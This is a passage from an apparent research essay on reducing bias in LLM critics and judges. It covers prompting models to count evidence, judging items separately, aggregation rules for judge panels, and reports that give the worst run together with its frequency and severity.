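Another option is to have the model count the evidence before it judges. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested this on summaries of product reviews and political tweets. The prompt asked the model to work out how many reviews were positive and how many negative, then write a summary that reflected those numbers. Five models summarized sets of 8 reviews or 30 tweets, some split evenly and some three to one. The table shows one measure for the reviews, which compares the mix of opinions in the summary with that in the source. Lower scores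 are better. Both prompts also asked the model to think step by step.

| Model | Without counting | With counting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.8 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | 30.0 |

Asking the models to count helped two of them, made almost no difference to GPT-4o, and made both Llama models worse on this measure, although the 70B model improved on the other three measures. In one printed example, the 8B model skipped the count and went straight to describing the reviews. Summaries reflected the source best when the prompt stated the true numbers, which suggests that giving a model the counts works better than asking it to count.

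This experiment also shows why accurate counts could help with opposite errors. They should increase the space given to minority opinions, which summaries tend to lose, and reduce the prominence of rare failures, which critics tend to give too much weight.

The coin-toss experiments are stronger evidence that a written count changes how a model weighs evidence. The models that reasoned first gave 64 tosses close to their proper weight. Li and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B count the heads in writing before estimating how many it expected in the next 100 tosses. When the share of heads in the list rose by 50 percentage points, its estimate rose by about 48 points, almost exactly as much as it should. Without counting, its estimate rose by only about 10 points.

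But the count has to be right, because the models' answers follow a wrong count as readily as a correct one. Qwen3-32B correctly counted the heads in a list of 64 coin tosses only 5% of the time. An error of one or two hardly matters when about half the tosses are heads, but counting two failures instead of one doubles the apparent failure rate.

A program can count without such errors, as one did for the statistics in the control study. Some agents now write such a program themselves. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent improving a prompt for HotpotQA sorted all 126 failures before it edited anything. It found 68 cases of wrong reasoning, 57 wordy answers, and 8 yes-or-no answers with unwanted explanations, with some failures in more than one group. A critic that read three of those failures could easily have missed how many were only wording problems.

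A correct count isn't always enough. In the coin experiments, models that answered without reasoning often gave a stated count the wrong weight. Li and colleagues conclude that the model must also calculate with the count. Before proposing any change, a critic could do this by writing down the most that a perfect repair could gain. For the CartPole policy that averaged 497.30 out of 500, this is 2.70 points. Nobody seems to have tested this on a critic.

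Warning a model about a bias is simpler, but the results are poor. In the CogBias experiments, Huang and colleagues found that prompts meant to counter bias worked well against a preference for the first option in a list, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement tasks, which included tests of base-rate neglect, and by 1.1% in the category that includes salience. Asking for more than one estimate does not reduce bias in all cases either, according to the title of *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026).

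### Judging items one at a time

A developer could have the model judge each run, review or document separately and use a program to combine the results. A vivid item then can't distort the judgement of the others, because the model never processes them together.

Aghaebe and colleagues did this with film reviews. One model read each review separately and recorded whether it was positive or negative about the plot, the acting and five other aspects. A program then combined these opinions, and a second model wrote a summary from the result. For comparison, the second model also wrote summaries directly from the full reviews, combining the opinions itself. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores, out of 10, for how well the summaries reflected how common each opinion was.

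| Model that wrote the summary | Combined while writing | Combined by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.31 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.83 | 6.23 |

The method greatly improved the results of the two Llama models, but it hardly changed those of the Qwen models and lowered GPT-5's score. The small models also had help from a model with 72 billion parameters, which had read the reviews for them. Separating the steps may not help a strong model much on this task. However, the reviews weren't chosen to include one especially vivid item, so the experiment doesn't test the case where separate judgements should help most.

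When a model judges results in separate calls, each call should leave out the scores from previous calls. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about an earlier evaluation. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect, though the paper tested them on only one combination of model and task.

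The rule for combining judgements can matter as much as the judgements themselves. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that model judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Suppose 14 judges each caught 25% of invalid outputs and wrongly rejected 4% of valid ones, and their mistakes were independent. A majority vote would catch about 1% of the invalid outputs. Rejecting an output whenever at least two judges objected would catch about 90%, but would also reject 11% of valid ones. The actual gain would be smaller because real judges share many of their mistakes. Even so, Jain and colleagues found that a minority veto of this kind removed much of the bias.

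A critic that reviews controllers should not let one failure veto a policy, since a good policy can have one bad run in 20. Averaging would be a mistake when checking whether an assistant ever deletes patient records, because even one deletion matters. A program can apply either rule, but someone still has to choose the one that suits the task.

### What a median and a mean can hide

The median rollout is perfect even if 9 of 20 runs fail. A critic shown that rollout next to a 45% failure rate has evidence of a serious problem with the policy but no record of what goes wrong. This is probably why the critic invented a cause for the failure at step 303. It did much the same with the policy that averaged 436 steps, where five runs had failed. It examined a perfect rollout and concluded that the cart was probably pushed too hard at the start of some other runs.

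When failures are rare and mild, a missing record does little harm, because even a perfect repair would improve very little. The harm is greater when failures are fairly common but still in the minority, and greater still when they are rare and severe.

The minimum score and the failure count show that something went wrong, but they show how serious it was only if the scoring accounts for severity. Suppose a booking assistant scores 1 for a completed booking and 0 for anything else. In 20 runs, it completes 17 bookings, fails to make two, and deletes a patient's record in the remaining run. The mean is 0.85, the minimum is 0, and the median is 1. An assistant that failed to make three bookings and completed the other 17 would have the same statistics. If a deletion does as much harm as 100 failed bookings, the first assistant did 34 times as much harm as the second (102 units against 3).

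Two systems for self-improving agents group similar failures but treat rare ones differently. *Ecdysis* (2026) describes a system that gives priority to groups that cover at least two tasks, because repeated failures on one task don't establish a general fault. The optimiser treats the groups as evidence and doesn't have to repair every one. The priority rule should protect against overreaction to a freak result, but it would also give low priority to a single catastrophic failure. The system in *HarnessEvolve* (2026) records the severity of each failure and allows groups of one, so that a rare but critical failure doesn't disappear into a larger group.

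Summaries can also leave out details an optimiser needs to make progress. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, agrees that one failed run is a poor guide, because it mixes random slips, such as a mistyped search pattern, with real faults in the software. But it cites experiments in which optimisers that received only scores or short summaries of single runs barely improved on the starting point. Optimisers did better when they could search a folder of full records and look for problems that recurred across dozens of runs. A critic with such access could read about a failure in detail and check how often it happened.

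### A report that includes the worst case

Reporting a danger without its size can mislead readers. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) attributes much of the alarm that followed to a failure to make this clear. A prompt that shows a critic the worst rollout without a count of similar failures also leaves out the size of the problem.

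A report can include the worst case along with the information needed to weigh it. For the booking assistant, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs | 20, drawn at random from last month's requests |
| Outcomes | 17 bookings completed, 2 bookings not made, 1 patient record deleted |
| Typical run | Run 8, which completed the booking |
| Worst run | Run 14, included because it did the most harm of the 20 |
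| Frequency | 1 deletion in 20 runs; estimated rate 9%, with a 95% range of 1% to 24% |
| Severity | One deletion does as much harm as 100 failed bookings |
| Possible gain per run | 5 units from preventing deletions, 0.1 from preventing failed bookings |
| Permitted change | Ask a member of staff to confirm before deleting a record |

The gains use the observed rates, so 5 is one-twentieth of 100. The entry for the worst run includes how that run was chosen, so that the reader doesn't treat it as a random sample. The last entry limits the damage a bad fix could do to the 17 bookings that went well.

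The same format would lead to a different decision for the CartPole policy that averaged 497.30. It would include the run that ended at step 446, with a note that this run was chosen because it had the lowest score. It would also show that the failure occurred in 1 of 20 runs and lost only 54 steps. Fixing it could add 2.7 points per run on average, so the permitted change could be "none".

This format is untested. In the control study, the three-rollout variant showed the worst run but not how often such runs occurred, and the full remedy gave the frequency but left out the run itself. Labels alone may not be enough. People who heard that a welfare recipient was atypical still generalised from her story, and the critic on Pong rebuilt a good policy around a failure it had itself called rare. The severity of the failure, the possible gain and the limit on changes may matter more than the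 frequency.

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the format could split the decision between two calls. In the first, the critic would get only the figures and decide whether any change is worth the risk. If it decided in favour of a change, it would get the worst run in the second call. The vivid failure could then influence how the critic repairs a policy, but not whether it does. This arrangement is also untested, and it would need a severity score that the program can calculate without including the failure itself in the first call.
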